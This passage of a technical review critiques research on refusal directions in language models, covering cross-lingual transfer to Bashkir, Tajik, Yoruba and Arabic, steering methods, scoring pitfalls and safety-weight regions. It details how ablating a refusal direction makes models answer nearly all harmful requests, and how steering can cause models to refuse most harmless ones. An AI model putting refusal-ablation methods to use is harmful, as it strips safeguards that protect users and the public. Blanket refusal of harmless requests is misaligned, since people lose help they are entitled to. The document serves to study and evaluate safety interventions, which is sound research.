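Of the 14 languages Wang and colleagues tested, only Yoruba was clearly low-resource, meaning that little digital text or few tools are available for training models. The refusal direction from Yoruba had little effect on most other languages, which could be a peculiarity of Yoruba or a more general problem. Two papers from 2026 add other languages. Ivanova extracted refusal directions from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Faruna, in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, used an English direction to try to restore refusal in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala, Hausa, Swahili and Arabic. Each is a small, single-author paper with results that conflict with some of its conclusions.

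### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova added machine translations in the three new languages, Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, to PolyRefuse, then repeated the pipeline of Wang and colleagues on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. She used her knowledge of Russian to check the Belarusian translations and of Farsi to check the Tajik ones. For Bashkir, a Turkic language, she could rely only on Turkish and the many Russian loanwords, and she trusts this check least.

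Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 61.5 percent in Yoruba, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. Ivanova calls Belarusian partially aligned and the last three strongly misaligned.

She then extracted a direction from each language except Yoruba and ablated it while the model answered requests in all four. The table shows the compliance rates.

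| Source of the ablated direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian columns are the most informative, because the model refused most of those requests to begin with. In both columns, the English direction worked best, followed by Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir. This supports Ivanova's main conclusion, that transfer is a matter of degree and depends on the source language. How often the model refuses in the source language doesn't fully explain the differences, because the Tajik direction worked much better than the Bashkir one even though the model refused Tajik requests even less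 often.

The other two columns are harder to interpret. The model complied with 87.9 percent of Bashkir requests without ablation and 88.6 percent with the Tajik direction ablated, so the high compliance rate after ablation doesn't show that the direction transfers.

### The normalised effect

To correct for these different starting points, Ivanova divided the change in compliance by the largest increase that was possible:

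$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the compliance rate as a fraction, and the denominator is the share of requests that the model refused before ablation. A normalised effect of 1 means ablation ended all refusals, 0 means no change, and a negative value means the model refused more often than before.

The Bashkir direction had a normalised effect of about −1.30 on Bashkir requests. The published percentages correspond to 503 answers and 69 refusals among the 572 requests before ablation, and 413 answers and 159 refusals afterwards. The effect is therefore

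$$\frac{413 - 503}{69} = \frac{-90}{69} \approx -1.30$$

Compliance in Bashkir fell by 15.7 percentage points. The same fall in Belarusian would give a score of only −0.21, because the score divides the change by the baseline refusal rate, which was 75.3 percent in Belarusian and 12.1 percent in Bashkir. A change of one percentage point moves the score by about 0.01 in English, 0.08 in Bashkir and 0.125 in Tajik, so different responses to a few Tajik requests can look like a sizeable effect. The highest possible score is always 1, but the lowest for Bashkir is about −7.

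These are the normalised effects for all 16 combinations.

| Source of the ablated direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any of the four languages, but her results for Belarusian requests contradict this. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance with those requests from 24.7 to 71.9 percent, a normalised effect of 0.63. She counts a smaller effect, 0.56 for the Belarusian direction on Tajik requests, as successful transfer.

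She also says that neither direction has a measurable effect on its own language or the other, which is true of the Tajik direction but not the Bashkir one. The −1.30 exaggerates the Bashkir change because compliance had little room to rise, but the change was still large, with refusals of Bashkir requests more than doubling. The 95 percent confidence interval for compliance after ablation was 68.4 to 76.1 percent, well below the original 87.9 percent. The ablation may have damaged the model's ability to use Bashkir, and the classifier may have counted some confused replies as refusals.

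For the Belarusian direction on Bashkir requests, the interval is 86.9 to 92.1 percent, which includes the original rate, so this direction may have had no effect. The intervals account only for the choice of test requests, but a different sample of training requests would also have produced a somewhat different direction.

### Adding the English direction

Adding a refusal direction has the opposite headroom problem, because refusals can rise more in languages where the model rarely refuses. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 24.7 to 1 percent in Belarusian, from 87.9 to 41 percent in Bashkir, and from 92.0 to 43 percent in Tajik.

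The paper describes the effect as weakest in Tajik, but the intervention removed about 53 percent of the compliant replies in both Bashkir and Tajik. These large changes show that the model can refuse in either language when given the English refusal direction. The paper has no matching test on harmless requests, so some of the new refusals may be unrelated to harm.

### A missing signal or a noisy estimate

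A Bashkir refusal direction could be weak because the model has no usable refusal signal in Bashkir, or because the researcher had to estimate the direction from requests that the model seldom refused.

The English row of the table shows that ablating the English refusal direction cut refusals from 69 to 13 in Bashkir and from 46 to 5 in Tajik. Most refusals in these two languages therefore depended on a direction the model also uses in English. These results don't fit the strongest form of the first explanation, that refusal in Bashkir and Tajik works by an unrelated mechanism or not at all.

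A model can also represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied 23 languages in three models. They averaged activations over ten high-resource languages to get a single direction from harmless to harmful prompts. They call it a harmfulness direction, but they took it from the final token of the prompt, so it is closer to what other papers call the refusal direction. They measured how often a random harmful prompt lay further along this direction than a random harmless one in the same language. In most languages it did so more than 85 percent of the time, and even the worst low-resource results were far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

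However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages tended to lie less far along the direction. Qwen2.5 7B refused only 4.4 percent of harmful requests in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm but still don't refuse. This makes a missing signal less likely in Ivanova's study but doesn't rule it out, because their 23 languages don't include Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik.

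The argument that the estimated refusal direction is noisy depends on Wang and colleagues' filter, which kept only harmful requests that the model tended to refuse. Ivanova says she replicated this pipeline, but doesn't report how many requests passed the filter in each language or which opening words she counted as refusals.

There may not have been enough refused requests for the usual sample of 128. The version of PolyRefuse that Aziz and colleagues extended has 260 harmful training requests per language. At the refusal rates in Ivanova's test set, about 31 of these would be refused in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. Either the directions came from far fewer than 128 requests, or the filter let through many that the model would answer. The filter could have done so because the refusal score uses only the probabilities of the first reply token.

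A short calculation shows how much a small sample matters. Let $r$ be the true difference in means and $V$ the total variance of the activations within each group. With $n_H$ harmful and $n_N$ harmless requests, the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{V}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\left(\dfrac{1}{n_H} + \dfrac{1}{n_N}\right)}}$$

If $V$ is ten times $\lVert r \rVert^2$, the similarity is 0.93 with 128 requests of each kind. It falls to 0.80 with only 20 harmful requests, and to 0.55 if the true difference is also half as long and $V$ is unchanged. Ablating a direction with a similarity of 0.55 removes about 30 percent of the component along the true one. The two explanations overlap because a weaker signal is also harder to estimate.

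Sampling noise probably can't explain everything. At the layer where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the cosine similarity between the English and Bashkir directions was about −0.01, far lower than in any of these examples. If the filter had kept only refused requests, and those refusals depended on the English direction, we would expect some overlap, so the filter may have kept the wrong requests. She also found that the Bashkir signal aligned best with English around layers 35 to 40 instead of 30, while the Tajik signal peaked around layers 20 to 25. Ablating directions from those layers would show whether those directions work better.

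In these languages, a refusal may also be weak evidence that a request is harmful. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8 percent of harmless ones. The model probably refused many of these requests because it didn't understand them. If so, keeping only refused requests would partly select for confusion, and their average activation would be a poor measure of harm. Ivanova doesn't give refusal rates for harmless requests in Bashkir or Tajik.

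The refusal signals in Bashkir and Tajik seem more likely to be weak and poorly estimated than absent. An easy control would be to extract the English direction again from only 20 or 30 refused requests. If that direction still transferred well, the small number of examples couldn't be the main reason for the Bashkir and Tajik results. Extracting a Bashkir direction from all the harmful requests, whether or not the model refuses them, would test the effect of filtering for refusals.

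Some of the results may be specific to Qwen. Aziz and colleagues built a system that adds their refusal direction whenever a classifier judges a request to be harmful. For 52.1 percent of all harmful requests in Amharic, the classifier recognised the harm and the system added the direction, but Qwen2.5 7B still answered. Gemma 2 9B did this for only 0.6 percent of harmful requests across six low-resource languages. The partial effect of adding the English direction in Bashkir and Tajik might therefore be smaller or larger in another model.

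### Raising activations to a minimum

Faruna's paper starts from the same idea that the English refusal direction exists in the model but low-resource requests don't activate it enough. He extracted a direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, mostly at layer 12, and applied it in Llama-3 8B, Llama-3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Instead of adding a fixed amount, he raised the component along the direction to a minimum $\alpha$:

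$$h' = h + \max\left(0,\ \alpha - h^{\top}\hat{v}\right)\hat{v}$$

With a minimum of 25, an activation with a component of 5 along the direction rises to 25, while one with a component of 30 does not change.

Setting a minimum value along the refusal direction can erase the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, whereas adding a constant preserves it. If a harmful prompt has a value of 12 and a harmless one has 4, adding 13 gives 25 and 17. A minimum of 25 raises both to 25, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. Testing on harmless requests is therefore essential.

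Faruna measured recovered refusals, the additional refusals as a share of all harmful requests. He used 100 harmful requests per language (90 for Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers) and 50 harmless ones. The table shows recovered refusals and the share of harmless requests that the steered model refused.

| Model | Language | Recovered refusals, in percentage points | Harmless requests refused |
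|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | Yoruba | 100 | not measured |
| | Igala | 100 | not measured |
| | Arabic | −20 | not measured |
| Mistral 7B | Igala | 75 | 6% |
| | Yoruba | 25 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hausa | 51 | 50% |
| | Igala | 49 | 6% |
| | Yoruba | 35 | 24% |
| | Arabic | −10 | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | Yoruba | 81 | 100% |
| | Igala | 81 | 100% |
| | Arabic | 21 | 96% |

In Llama-3 8B, the intervention made the model refuse practically everything. The Hausa result in Qwen is little better, because the model also refused half of the harmless requests. The abstract's claim that harmless requests were little affected in Mistral and Qwen holds only for some languages and intervention strengths.

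The best results are for Igala in Mistral and Qwen, which refused many more harmful requests but few harmless ones. Even these results may overstate the recovery, because Faruna found in a manual check that most "refusals" in the smaller models were statements of uncertainty about the language. It is odd that a model would express uncertainty for most harmful Igala requests but so few harmless ones, and 50 harmless requests are too few to explain the difference with much confidence.

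The 70B results look strongest, and a manual check found that 92 percent of the Yoruba refusals and 84 percent of the Igala ones were genuine. But without a test on harmless requests, it is unclear whether the model distinguishes them from harmful ones. The KL divergence from the unsteered model was 3.53 for Yoruba and 2.58 for Igala, both above Faruna's limit of 2.5, yet he describes it as near zero and infers that the model's abilities survived.

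### Steering with a single feature

Faruna also steered Llama-3 8B with a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. He used one feature that was active on harmful prompts and inactive on harmless ones. This recovered 70 points of refusal in Igbo and 53 in Hausa, but only 6 in Yoruba.

He didn't measure how often this method refuses harmless requests, though he writes that it avoids refusing them. He argues that a KL divergence below 1 rules out a collapse on harmless requests, but in his own Qwen results the model refused half of the harmless Hausa requests at a divergence of 0.49. The argument also wouldn't apply at the strength that gave the 70-point recovery in Igbo, where the divergence was 2.35.

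### Drift and the Arabic results

Faruna attributes the poor Arabic results to a geometric mismatch with English. His measure of mismatch, Refusal Centroid Drift, is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average activation for harmful English prompts and the average for harmful prompts in the other language. (In *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), an earlier benchmark, the same name refers to how much refusal behaviour is lost between English and another language.)

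In Llama-3 8B, drift from English was 0.90 for Arabic and 0.95 for Yoruba and Swahili. Despite Yoruba's greater drift, steering the 70B model raised refusal by 100 points in Yoruba and lowered it by 20 in Arabic. The comparison isn't exact because drift was measured in the 8B model, but there too, steering increased refusal far more in Yoruba than in Arabic.

The measure also has little to do with refusal, because the average activation for harmful prompts includes everything the model represents about the language. Suppose the first coordinate reflects the language and the second reflects refusal. English prompts average (4, 3) when harmful and (4, 0) when harmless, and Arabic prompts average (−4, 3) and (−4, 0). The two harmful averages have a cosine similarity of −0.28, so the drift is 1.28, even though subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the same refusal direction,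 (0, 3), in both languages. A useful measure would do this subtraction first, as Wang and colleagues did when they found parallel directions.

Faruna writes that steering reduced refusal in Arabic at every strength, but his tables show no change in Qwen at the lowest strength and a gain of 21 points in Llama-3 8B. Llama-3 also refused 96 percent of harmless Arabic requests, so the gain doesn't mean that steering worked. The reported gain can't be right either, because the unsteered model already refused 90 percent of harmful Arabic requests and could gain at most 10 points. The baselines and gains for Hausa, Igbo and Swahili in the same model also add up to more than 100 percent. The baselines and the steered results may come from different runs or different ways of counting refusals.

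Faruna's proposed rule for when to use the method has similar problems. Faruna warns against using it in languages where the unsteered model refuses fewer than 15 percent of harmful requests, citing ceiling effects. But refusal has the most room to increase in these languages, and steering raised Qwen's refusal rate in Igala from 2 to 51 percent.

### Arabic in the two studies

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, nearly eliminated refusal in Arabic by ablating refusal directions from other languages. When they added refusal directions, they singled out only Yoruba as resistant. Several differences in method could explain the disagreement.

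| | Wang and colleagues | Faruna |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | ablation at every layer, or addition at one layer | raising the component to a minimum at one layer |
| Choice of direction | search over layers and template positions, using validation requests | one layer per model, from pilot runs for layer 12 |
| Harmful Arabic requests | 572, machine-translated | 100, translated or adapted |
| Identifying refusals | translation into English, then a classifier | automatic method not described |

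Part of the disagreement arises because the models already refused most harmful Arabic requests without steering. In the earlier study, unsteered Llama-3.1 8B refused about 94 percent of them, so there were many refusals for ablation to remove, but almost no room for addition to produce more. The conference abstract of *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* also reports a high unsteered refusal rate in Arabic, 80 to 90 percent for Llama-3. These high rates explain why steering produced little benefit, but not why refusals fell.

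The fall might have occurred because the intervention was too strong. Aziz and colleagues found that refusal in Qwen2.5 7B peaked at a certain strength of addition, and that high-resource languages peaked at a lower strength. A language in which the model already refuses well may therefore be close to its peak before steering starts. In Faruna's single-feature experiment, the loss in Arabic grew from 5 points at the weakest setting to 83 at four times that strength, as expected if more steering only did more damage. He also generated replies with a strong penalty on repeated tokens, which could make damaged replies worse.

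Studies disagree even on how often Qwen2.5 7B refuses harmful Arabic requests. Faruna found that it refused only 11 percent before steering, while Wang and colleagues found about 84 percent and Aziz and colleagues 82.5 percent. The last two used the same test requests but different judges, so their agreement can't be explained only by how they identified refusals.

The refusal detector could have produced such a low rate by missing Arabic phrases. Faruna also doesn't mention a chat template and names this model without the word "Instruct", so he may have omitted the template or used the base model, either of which could lower the rate. The requests may also differ in difficulty. In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, he lists native-speaker checks of the Arabic prompts and an Arabic refusal direction as future work.

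Rerunning his method on the PolyRefuse requests, with the chat template and the earlier study's classifier, would help distinguish between these possibilities. Until then, a 10-point drop from a disputed baseline of 11 percent is weak evidence that English refusal directions don't work in Arabic.

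## Checking whether an intervention result carries over

"The English refusal direction works in Arabic" could mean that activations for harmful and harmless Arabic requests differ along that direction, that the model relies on this difference when it refuses, that changing activations along the direction changes how often the model refuses, or that ablating it leads to harmful answers. Each of these claims needs its own test, as do the equivalent claims about a raw completion or a changed template.

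| Claim about the new format | Test in that format |
|---|---|
| The direction exists | Check whether new harmful and harmless requests differ along it |
| The model normally uses it | Remove only that difference and see whether refusals stop |
| Changing it alters refusal | Ablate or add it, and compare with a random direction |
| Altered refusal yields harmful answers | Judge the content of the replies that aren't refusals |

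### Existence and use

The existence of a vector that separates two groups of examples is the easiest claim to check because it needs only recorded activations. But a vector that separates them clearly may not control the model's behaviour. Across many behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no correlation between how strongly a vector separates the groups and how well adding it steers the model.

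A direction that controls refusal in one format can also be nearly inactive in another, as Epifantsev and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. They traced this to the instruction to reply with just a letter. They gave Llama-3.1 8B questions it usually refused in open-ended form, adding only four options and the cue "Answer:", and the probability of a typical refusal opening was about 0.5. Adding the letter-only instruction, in either the system message or the user's message, cut this to about 0.05. A sentence introducing the question as multiple choice had much less effect.

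Changing the prompt format usually changes several things at once. Removing a chat template, for example, removes the speaker labels, the end-of-turn marker and often a system message. A good test varies these one at a time.

Ablating the direction made refusal openings less likely on the open-ended questions but barely affected the multiple-choice answers. Anyone who tested only the multiple-choice version could wrongly conclude that the direction has no role in refusal.

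Ablation can also make a direction look more important than it is, as in the earlier example where the refusal direction contributed 3 to every prompt and a different component identified the harmful ones. A stricter test sets the component to its average for harmless requests in the same format:

$$x' = x + \left(m_{\text{harmless}} - \hat{r}^{\top}x\right)\hat{r}$$

In that example $m_{\text{harmless}}$ is 3, so the activation doesn't change and the model still refuses. If harmful requests instead averaged 8 along the direction and harmless ones 2, the intervention would lower the harmful ones to 2. If the model then refused less often, that would show it had been using the difference.

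### Non-refusals and harmful answers

Ivanova measured both compliance and harm in Belarusian. Ablating the English direction raised the compliance rate from 0.24 to 0.99 and the attack success rate from 0.16 to 0.91. Both rose by 0.75, so nearly all the additional compliant answers seem to have been harmful.

The two rates differed by 0.08 both before and after ablation, but about a third of the compliant replies were harmless before ablation, compared with about one in twelve afterwards. A researcher therefore can't estimate harm by multiplying every compliance rate by the same factor.

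A reply that a judge calls harmful may still be wrong or useless. The multiple-choice experiments had an answer key, so researchers could check accuracy. Llama was about as accurate on the questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused, so the lack of refusal did make hazardous knowledge available. In a language the model handles poorly, harmless questions of similar difficulty could show how much accurate help it can give.

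### Token positions and layers

If a researcher reuses the token position and layer chosen for the source format, a failure in the new format could mean that either the direction or the extraction point doesn't transfer. In Ivanova's study, the Bashkir and Tajik signals peaked at different layers from the one she used for English.

The best layer and token position for extracting a direction can depend on the intervention. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took Llama-3 8B's direction for addition from layer 16 at position −2, and its direction for ablation from layer 12 at position −5.

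One solution is to report two results, one with the original position and layer and one with the position and layer chosen by a new search in the target format. The search needs its own validation requests, because the best of 160 candidates will look better than it is on the requests used to choose it. Raw completions have no shared template tokens, so researchers could end every request with the same punctuation mark to make the final positions more comparable.

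### Refusal tokens and phrases

The refusal metric depends on a list of opening tokens, which differs by language. For Qwen2.5 7B, Wang and colleagues used "I" and "As" in English, and "Es" and "Ich" in German. Suppose a model starts a German reply with "Ich" with probability 0.9 and with "I" with probability 0.001. The metric is log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, if only "Ich" is on the list. If only "I" is on the list, the metric is log(0.001/0.999), about −6.9, so there appears to be no refusal for ablation to remove.

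Tokens used to detect refusal need checking against complete replies, even when they are in the right language. Epifantsev and colleagues found that "I" opened 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals but only 1.7 percent of its other replies. That supports using "I" as a proxy for refusal on their open-ended English questions, but in other formats "I" might open many ordinary answers.

Phrase matching over the whole reply has similar problems. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 refused a German request for help with a campaign, using a sentence that means "I can't and won't help you with that". An English phrase list would miss this and count the reply as compliance. After ablation, Gemma 2 warned in German that the campaign could be problematic, then offered ideas for it. A list that included such warnings would wrongly count this reply as a refusal.

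A classifier can judge the whole reply, but it may work less well outside English. Wang and colleagues therefore translated replies into English before classifying them, which adds translation errors. Their published quality check covers the translated requests, not the replies, and leaves out Chinese and Japanese. Its two measures also rank languages differently, with Yoruba scoring above Thai and Korean on word overlap but lowest of all on similarity in meaning.

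To see how such errors affect a comparison, let $\pi$ be the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of refusals that the whole scoring procedure detects, and $f$ the share of other replies that it wrongly calls refusals. The measured rate is

$$p = s\pi + f(1 - \pi)$$

Suppose ablation lowers the true refusal rate from 90 to 10 percent in both English and another language. If $s$ is 0.98 and $f$ is 0.02 in English, the measured rate falls from 88.4 to 11.6 percent. If $s$ is 0.70 and $f$ is 0.10 in the other language, the measured rate falls only from 64 to 16 percent. The ablation would seem to work much better in English even though its true effect is the same.

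Speakers of the language could estimate $s$ and $f$ from samples of replies taken before and after the intervention. They would need both samples because ablation can change how replies are worded, and therefore how often the procedure makes mistakes.

### Incoherent and uncertain replies

Scoring methods can classify the same incoherent reply in opposite ways. Phrase matching counts it as compliance, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, told their judge model to mark incoherent or repetitive replies as safe, even if they mentioned harmful content. If an intervention made 30 percent of replies incoherent, the compliance rates from the two methods could differ by 30 percentage points.

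Statements of uncertainty cause a similar problem because they often look like refusals. Faruna checked manually and found many such statements among the responses counted as refusals in low-resource languages. When Joad and colleagues steered the model by adding a direction extracted from incomplete requests, it gave short expressions of confusion, which their refusal classifier could count alongside refusals on grounds of harm.

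Researchers could avoid much of this ambiguity by reporting refusals because of harm, statements of inability, incoherent replies, harmless answers and harmful answers separately.

### A transfer grid

To build a transfer grid, researchers extract a direction in each format and test it in every format. Ivanova did this across four languages, but she reported no results for a random direction or for harmless requests.

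The table below shows a two-by-two grid for a chat template and raw completions, with added rows for no intervention and a random direction. The numbers are invented. The requests are in English. The interventions are ablations, except for the random one, which subtracts a change of equal size along a random direction.

| Direction | Refused, chat template | Refused, raw completion | Harmful answers, chat template | Harmful answers, raw completion |
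|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 3% | 15% |
| Random | 93% | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| From the chat template | 4% | 25% | 88% | 45% |
| From raw completions | 50% | 10% | 42% | 35% |

Without intervention, the model refuses 60 percent of the harmful raw-completion prompts, so there are enough refusals to test whether ablation removes them. Ablating the template direction lowers the refusal rate to 25 percent. Ablating a direction extracted from raw completions lowers it to 10 percent, which is the baseline for judging how well the template direction transfers.

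One way to summarise transfer is to divide the effect of the direction from the other format by the effect of the format's own direction, after subtracting the effect of the random direction from both. If $p$ is the refusal rate after each intervention,

$$T = \frac{p_{\text{random}} - p_{\text{other format}}}{p_{\text{random}} - p_{\text{same format}}}$$

From template to raw completion, $T$ is (55 − 25)/(55 − 10), or about 0.67. From raw completion to template, it is (93 − 50)/(93 − 4), or about 0.48. $T$ compares the change with the change produced by the format's own direction, whereas Ivanova's normalised effect compares it with the largest change possible. $T$ isn't useful when the format's own direction has little effect, and it would be misleading for Bashkir, where ablating the language's own direction increased refusals.

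In raw completions, the model's own direction removes more refusals than the template direction but produces fewer harmful answers (see the harmful-answer columns). With the model's own direction, 55 percent of replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers, compared with 30 percent with the template direction. In those replies, the model may be continuing the user's text or writing nonsense.

Testing the model on harmless requests helps distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose it responds sensibly to 80 percent of harmless raw-completion prompts without intervention, 77 percent with the template direction ablated, and 45 percent with the raw-completion direction ablated. Ablating the raw-completion direction then removes refusals partly by damaging the model. Its effect would therefore be a poor standard for comparison, and 0.67 would understate how well the template direction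 transfers.

These invented results would support the claims that the template direction affects refusal in raw completions and that ablating it leads to harmful answers. They wouldn't show whether the model normally uses that direction in raw completions. Testing that would require recording activations and setting the component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts.

Detecting small differences also requires enough test requests. With 100 requests, a refusal rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the gap between no intervention and the random direction could be chance. With 572 requests, as in PolyRefuse, the margin is about 4 points. These margins reflect only variation between test requests. Extracting each direction several times from different training requests would also show how much the directions vary.

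Including harmless requests is even more important in a grid that tests addition. Joad and colleagues added directions from 11 categories of refusal to Gemma 2 9B. With every direction, the model refused at least 92 percent of the requests it should refuse, but also at least 93 percent of the harmless ones. So if adding a direction found in one format causes refusal in another, that is weak evidence that the two formats share that particular direction.

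### Random directions

When an intervention adds the refusal vector, a random control vector needs to have the same length. For ablation, two directions of length one can remove very different amounts of the activation. In Epifantsev and colleagues' measurements, a reference set of harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with the refusal direction, so ablating that direction would remove a component about 34 percent as long as the activation. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically remove about 1.6 percent, so it is too weak a control.

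To match the size of the change, the random intervention can subtract the same amount along a random unit vector $\hat{u}$:

$$x' = x - \left(\hat{r}^{\top}x\right)\hat{u}$$

One random vector isn't enough as a control, because some random vectors may happen to affect refusal. The later abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise harmful compliance from 0 percent to between 1 and 13 percent.

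Random vectors don't resemble the directions a model uses for meaningful concepts, so a vector for an unrelated trait is a useful second control. But it must not overlap much with the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4 to 42 percent. Across steering vectors, the change in attack success correlated with their overlap with the refusal direction, and removing the overlapping component reduced the vectors' effect.

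*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, ablating the refusal direction from a steering vector didn't fully restore safety. A single refusal direction may therefore miss something that matters for refusal.

### One direction or several

Joad and colleagues studied this across 11 categories, including hate speech, requests that a model lacks the ability to fulfil, and questions too incomplete to answer. They extracted a direction from each category and a single direction from prompts mixed across the categories. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of category directions typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows what share of refusals ablating each kind of direction removed.

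| Model | Directions from one category | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0–14.1% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction worked far better than most others, especially in Gemma. The figures for the main safety direction are surprisingly low, at 1.8 to 14.1 percent. They are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating this direction nearly eliminates safety refusals, and with the much larger effects Arditi and colleagues found.

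A simple model shows why mixing categories could help. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a category-specific part of equal length, with all the parts at right angles to each other. Any two categories' directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is in the middle of the observed range. Each direction has a squared cosine similarity of 0.5 with the shared part, so ablating one category's direction leaves half of the shared component. Averaging the directions of 11 categories shrinks the specific parts relative to the shared part, so ablating the average leaves only one twelfth.

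The same could happen with languages or templates. If a direction from one template fails in a raw completion, it may be too specific to that template. A direction averaged over several formats, excluding the test format, would be a fairer test of whether the formats share a component.

The mixed direction is still a single direction, so its success doesn't show that refusal needs several. But it also left 13 to 31 percent of refusals in place. To test whether other directions account for these, one can ablate several at once:

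$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

Here the columns of $Q$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Removing more dimensions is likely to cause more damage, so the control should remove components of the same size along the same number of random directions, and the test should include harmless requests. If ablating the shared direction doesn't stop refusals in a new format, but ablating a second direction as well does, refusal in that format probably depends on something the first direction misses. The harmfulness direction at the end of the request is one candidate.

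Ablation can change which components matter. Joad and colleagues cite research on refusal features that stay dormant until an intervention suppresses earlier ones. If the model has such a backup feature in a given format, ablating the refusal direction could fail to stop refusals even though the model normally uses that direction in that format.

Joad and colleagues also broke the directions down with sparse autoencoders and found a small set of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a topic or style. This is consistent with the directions having a shared part, but they looked for these features only in English and at one position, a template token just before the reply, so the features may differ in other formats.

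### Safety-related weights found with different datasets

Some researchers look for safety in a model's weights instead of its activations, trying to find a small set of weights that a developer could protect during fine-tuning. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether methods for finding such a set return the same weights when the dataset changes.

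They applied each method to ten datasets, which gave ten regions, and divided the number of weights or neurons in all ten regions by the number in at least one. The result is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if no weight or neuron is in all ten. They then removed the parts that the same method also identified as important for harmless tasks.

| What the method selects | Overlap of the ten regions | Overlap without parts used for harmless tasks |
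|---|---|---|
| Individual weights, by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Individual weights, by effect on outputs | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons (rows or columns of weights) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights in a small fine-tuning add-on | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

A fourth method looks for whole safety layers. Its first stage gave consistent results across the datasets, but Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the second stage, which is meant to pinpoint those layers. They conclude that current methods don't reliably find a safety region that stays the same across datasets.

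The regions are more similar than they appear from the overlap scores, because a weight is excluded from the common set if it is missing from the region for even one of the ten datasets. With regions of equal size, an overlap of 0.29 means that between 31 and 80 percent of each region is common to all ten, depending on how the remaining weights overlap. If each method had picked 1 percent of the weights at random, the overlap would be practically zero. The methods therefore find some of the same weights repeatedly, but much of what they find also depends on the data.

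The choice of datasets can make a region look more stable than it is. Nine of the ten datasets for the neuron method came from the same source. When Li and colleagues added one of these nine last, the overlap, excluding parts used for harmless tasks, fell by only 3.3 percent. When they added the dataset from the original study last, it fell by 23.7 percent. Testing repeated samples of English requests in one template could similarly lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a result carries over to another language or format.

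Li and colleagues used mostly English data and didn't vary the template, so their results don't measure transfer between formats. They also compared the locations of weights, not the effects of changing them. Two partly different sets of weights could support the same refusals. A transfer grid could test this by removing the weights found with Thai requests and measuring refusal in English, and vice versa. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights would serve as a control.
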